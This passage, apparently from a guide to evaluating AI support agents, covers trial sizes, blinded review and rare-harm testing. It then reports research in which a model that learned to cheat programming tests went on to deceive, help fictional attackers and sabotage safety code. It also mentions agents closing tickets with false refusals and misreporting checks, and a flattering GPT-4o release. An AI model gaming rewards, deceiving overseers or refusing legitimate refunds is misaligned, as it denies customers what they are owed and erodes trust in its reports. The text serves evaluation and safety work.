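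Small trials can't detect most useful differences. In T-Tech's larger test, the rate of repeat contact within 48 hours differed by 5.2 percentage points between systems. With about 17,500 conversations per system, the 95% margin of error is roughly one point. With 200 per system, it would be about nine points, too wide to distinguish a 5.2-point difference from chance.

When a measure depends on what customers do later, every customer needs the same waiting time. If a shop counts customers who come back within 14 days and runs an eight-day trial, it can't calculate the final rate until 22 days after the start. Counting on day eight would make both agents look better than they are, because the most recent customers would not have had time to come back.

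A platform can likewise assign accounts at random to the two agents and compare how many removals it reverses on appeal per 1,000 posts each agent handles. This is safer than comparing the share of appeals that succeed, which depends heavily on who appeals. The platform needs to allow the same number of days for appeals against each agent's decisions. To measure missed scams, it still needs expert labels on a random sample of the posts each agent left up.

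Expert reviewers should not know which agent handled a case, and they need to see the records as well as the conversation. Even in a large review, the error rate may be based on only a few errors. T-Tech's assessors read 800 conversations from each candidate, so the critical-error rates of 0.9% and 3.1% correspond to about seven and 25 conversations. The later review's rate of 0.7% is based on five conversations with critical errors, and its interval is 0.3% to 1.6%.

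If reviewers find no errors in 300 conversations, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that an agent discloses personal data in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000 conversations without a disclosure. For harms this rare, a company has to rely on blocking the agent's access to certain tools and on test cases designed to provoke them. Behaviour that users like also needs special tests, as OpenAI learned when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o that had done well in user trials.

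### When reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to hack one reward may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it became more likely to deceive, cooperate with fictional attackers and sabotage code meant for safety research, although the training rewarded none of these behaviors.

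The most direct remedy is to repair the tests or penalise cheating. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise worked surprisingly well. The model still cheated, but this no longer led to most of the other misconduct. Anthropic's explanation is that the instruction breaks the link the model has learned between cheating and being generally dishonest.

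The experiment shows that such spread can happen, but not how often in ordinary training, because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats and chosen tasks they knew to be vulnerable. All the training tasks involved programming, so it is unclear whether an agent that learns to close tickets with false refusals would become dishonest in other ways. A support team also can't rely on the permissive instruction alone, because it doesn't stop the false refusals, each of which deprives a customer of a refund.

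If a team discovers a serious hack, repairing the reward and continuing to train the same model may not be enough. It is safer to go back to a version saved before the hack appeared and train it with the repaired reward. The team should then test for dishonesty that the reward never covered, with the agent using its tools as it would in service. For instance, the refund tool could return an error just before the customer asks whether her money is on its way, or a supervisor could ask the agent whether it checked an account that the log shows it never opened.
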